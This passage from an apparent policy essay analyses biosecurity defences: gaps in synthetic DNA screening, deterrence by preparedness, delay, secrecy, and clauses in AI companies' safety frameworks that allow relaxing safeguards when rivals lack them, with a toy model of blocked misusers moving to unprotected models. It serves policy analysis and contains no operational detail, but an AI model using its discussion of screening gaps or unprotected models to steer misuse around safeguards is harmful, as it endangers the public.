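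Obtaining synthetic DNA is the shared step that biosecurity specialists discuss most. Scientists order the DNA from specialist companies or make it on benchtop machines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes this step as the point where digital ideas become physical reality. At that point, a supplier can check what the customer has ordered and who they are.

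Guarding a step helps defenders only while attackers need that step. According to Wang (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on new American rules, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that a focus on synthetic DNA leaves open other ways of producing dangerous pathogens. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write for the foundation Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, that screening could become less robust than they had hoped and that they would then give it lower priority. They are also starting a programme on other shared steps, including the use of contract research companies and automated laboratories.

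### How complete DNA screening is

Nucleic acid screening in the United States was voluntary at first. Researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and the government issued its first guidance for suppliers in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research funding.

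NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are and report suspicious orders. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

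The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. This indicates the size of the gap in legitimate research, but we can infer little from it about attackers, who may not be doing recognised research at all. The gap is much larger outside the United States. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so.

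The value of screening does not rise in proportion to the number of suppliers that do it. If 80% of suppliers screen perfectly and an attacker chooses one at random, screening stops the order 80% of the time. If attackers can tell the suppliers apart, it could stop far fewer. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, therefore combines four goals for 2030:

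- More than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers.
- Attackers cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.
- Legitimate customers can still buy genetic material cheaply and easily.
- In realistic tests, 90% of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences.

If the last figure refers to suppliers that screen, meeting both numerical goals exactly would mean that about 72% of all suppliers catch a dangerous order. If every supplier screened, this would rise to 90%, and there would be no need to hide which ones do.

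NTI wants Congress to merge two bills, one from each chamber, into a law that covers every supplier and every customer. Major American suppliers support legislation for the whole market, despite the usual objection that such a law burdens honest researchers and businesses. They support it because suppliers that screen now have to compete with others that save money by not screening. A law would also be harder to reverse than an executive policy, which a later administration can change.

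Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but he told Science that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it, Wang reports.

American law cannot directly cover foreign suppliers that sell only outside the United States. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening. According to Zakaria and colleagues, many poorer countries do not require screening because their governments have not yet considered it, rather than because anyone opposes it. If so, offering these countries affordable tools and model rules could close much of the gap in screening.

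### Limiting the damage after an attack

Vaccines, hospital capacity and emergency plans reduce the harm from attack routes nobody has thought of, including those that attackers choose after encountering another defence. In the formula, they lower both *H* and the harm done by attackers who switch. Gronvall calls screening only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital readiness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists discussion called such capacity "no-regret" because it is useful in many kinds of emergency.

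Governments have traditionally paid less attention to limiting what an attack can achieve than to preventing one. Mair and Mair examined eight American measures against the development of biological weapons by states. All eight made developing weapons harder and four made discovery more likely, but only one, the national stockpile of medicines, reduced what an attacker could expect to achieve. They proposed a medical research effort against infectious disease on the scale of the Apollo programme. An adversary trying to keep up would need a larger weapons programme, which others would be more likely to notice.

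Preparation can therefore deter attacks as well as limit them. Danzig's example is the large American stockpile of smallpox vaccine. An attacker who wanted to weaken the United States might realise that it would be better protected from a smallpox epidemic than other countries, and that it could gain influence by sharing the vaccine. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases a national strategy on this kind of deterrence, with chapters on detection, attribution, response and resilience as well as prevention. Such deterrence should work best on attackers with political aims, and much less well on those who want revenge or simply want to kill.

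False alarms make early detection difficult. BioWatch, an American programme to detect biological attacks on cities, has had repeated false alarms, often caused by harmless natural microbes, and officials lost trust in it. Even a small error rate is enough to cause this problem. Suppose that 30 cities each take one reading a day, one reading in 10,000 gives a false alarm, and a real attack happens once in 50 years. There would then be about 55 false alarms for every real attack.

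Danzig suggested checking the health of police officers, firefighters and postal workers, whose work takes them all over a city. An attack that infected nobody in such a group would probably have missed much of the population too. Because this method detects the harm itself, it works even for diseases that are not on any list. But by the time these workers show signs of infection, other people are infected as well.

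Readiness also needs funding in years without an attack. Early in 2026, Transformer reported that the US government had laid off nearly a quarter of its health department's staff, greatly reducing its ability to trace diseases and distribute vaccines. The administration has since begun to revive its biosecurity work because of fears about AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. Experienced staff and working laboratories take longer to rebuild than to cut, so a defence planned to cover many kinds of attack may still be weak when an attack comes.

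### Buying time

A narrow defence may be worth having even if attackers eventually get round it, because they need time to learn another route. Suppose there is one would-be attack a year for ten years. Blocking route A works immediately, but after three years everyone who would have used it switches to route B. A broad defence that halves the harm from every route takes five years to build.

| Defence | Total harm over ten years |
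|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| Broad defence, from the sixth year | 675 |
| Block A now | 436 |
| Both | 291 |

The broad defence is better in the long run, since it leaves 45 units of harm a year, compared with 58 for blocking A. But it allows so much more harm at first that it would need another 18 years to bring its total down to the same level as blocking A's. Doing both is best if the defender has the resources.

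A temporary defence can take away the pressure to build a lasting one. If officials block A and then cancel the broad defence, total harm over the ten years is 436 instead of 291, although the yearly figures may look good at first.

The value of a delay also depends on what defenders can finish in that time. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in cyberattacks, which is long enough to repair a good deal of software. It is far too short to develop a new drug or vaccine, for which Danzig allowed ten years. Companies have since become much faster and developed the first COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, but production and distribution took longer.

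Defenders can waste the time they gain by delaying attackers. A delay of a few months is of little use to a government relying on evidence about three-year-old AI models. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists discussion pointed out that research guiding policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models created in 2022.

### What to keep secret

Attackers can learn from a published assessment where defences are weak. Danzig recommends that governments practise responding to diseases for which they have no drugs, but classify these exercises because the results could encourage or guide attackers. The same concern applies to ASB's example of defenders who test ten countermeasures and find the one that does not work.

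When an assessment is secret, outsiders cannot correct its mistakes. The National Research Council found the faults in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment only because the Department of Homeland Security asked it to look. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists discussion suggested a compromise for tests of AI models, which is to publish the general findings and share sensitive details only with selected people. Those people need enough independence to say that an assessment is wrong.

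Since a secret vaccine stockpile deters nobody, a government might announce its strong defences and keep quiet about its weak ones. But if it always did this, attackers could infer that any defence it hadn't announced was weak. To prevent that, it has to keep some strong defences secret too, and lose some of their deterrent effect.

Danzig doubts that secrecy can do much in the long run for detectors that are fixed in place and look only for known threats. Secrecy may hide how they work, but it does not help them detect a new disease. Large defensive programmes are also hard to hide, because they need factories, trials and public money. A defence that would fail as soon as attackers understood it is therefore a poor choice against a danger that will last for decades.

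### When a rival has weaker safeguards

An AI company's safeguards can shift attackers to a rival that offers a similar model with fewer safeguards. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents set out the tests and protections a company intends to use as its models become more capable. The frameworks of the three leading American developers all allow some flexibility to respond to what other companies do.

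The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

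Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends for the industry.

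The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was the least specific about conditions. It recommended some protections to the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company uses them, and said that Google's own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound if nearly every blocked user moves to the rival and gets equally good help there. Then *dr* is close to 1, and a company's safeguards do little except keep the company from being implicated. Zhipu's engineers behaved this way, but less expert users may not.

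Suppose 99 people want to misuse AI and divide equally among three similar models. A model with safeguards blocks all 33 of its users, but 40% of them then find a model without safeguards, if there is one.

| Models without safeguards | People who get help |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One | About 59 |
| Two | About 79 |
| Three | 99 |

The first company to drop its safeguards does the most damage, because it helps both its own users and those whom the other two turn away. But the second to do so still adds about 20 people, so it cannot assume its contribution is negligible. Its contribution would be negligible only if almost everyone it blocked had already found the unprotected model.

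OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk would rule out this second step, but the company would need information from its rivals to measure how many blocked users move to them. A company that guesses has a commercial reason to guess high, because a high figure lets it relax safeguards that annoy paying customers.

In the same example, persuading the one unprotected developer to add safeguards prevents misuse by about 59 people, three times as many as the second company stops by keeping its own safeguards. This makes Anthropic's promise to press for regulation more valuable than it may seem, provided the company does so before lowering any of its safeguards. For open-weight models, governments would have to act before the models are released.
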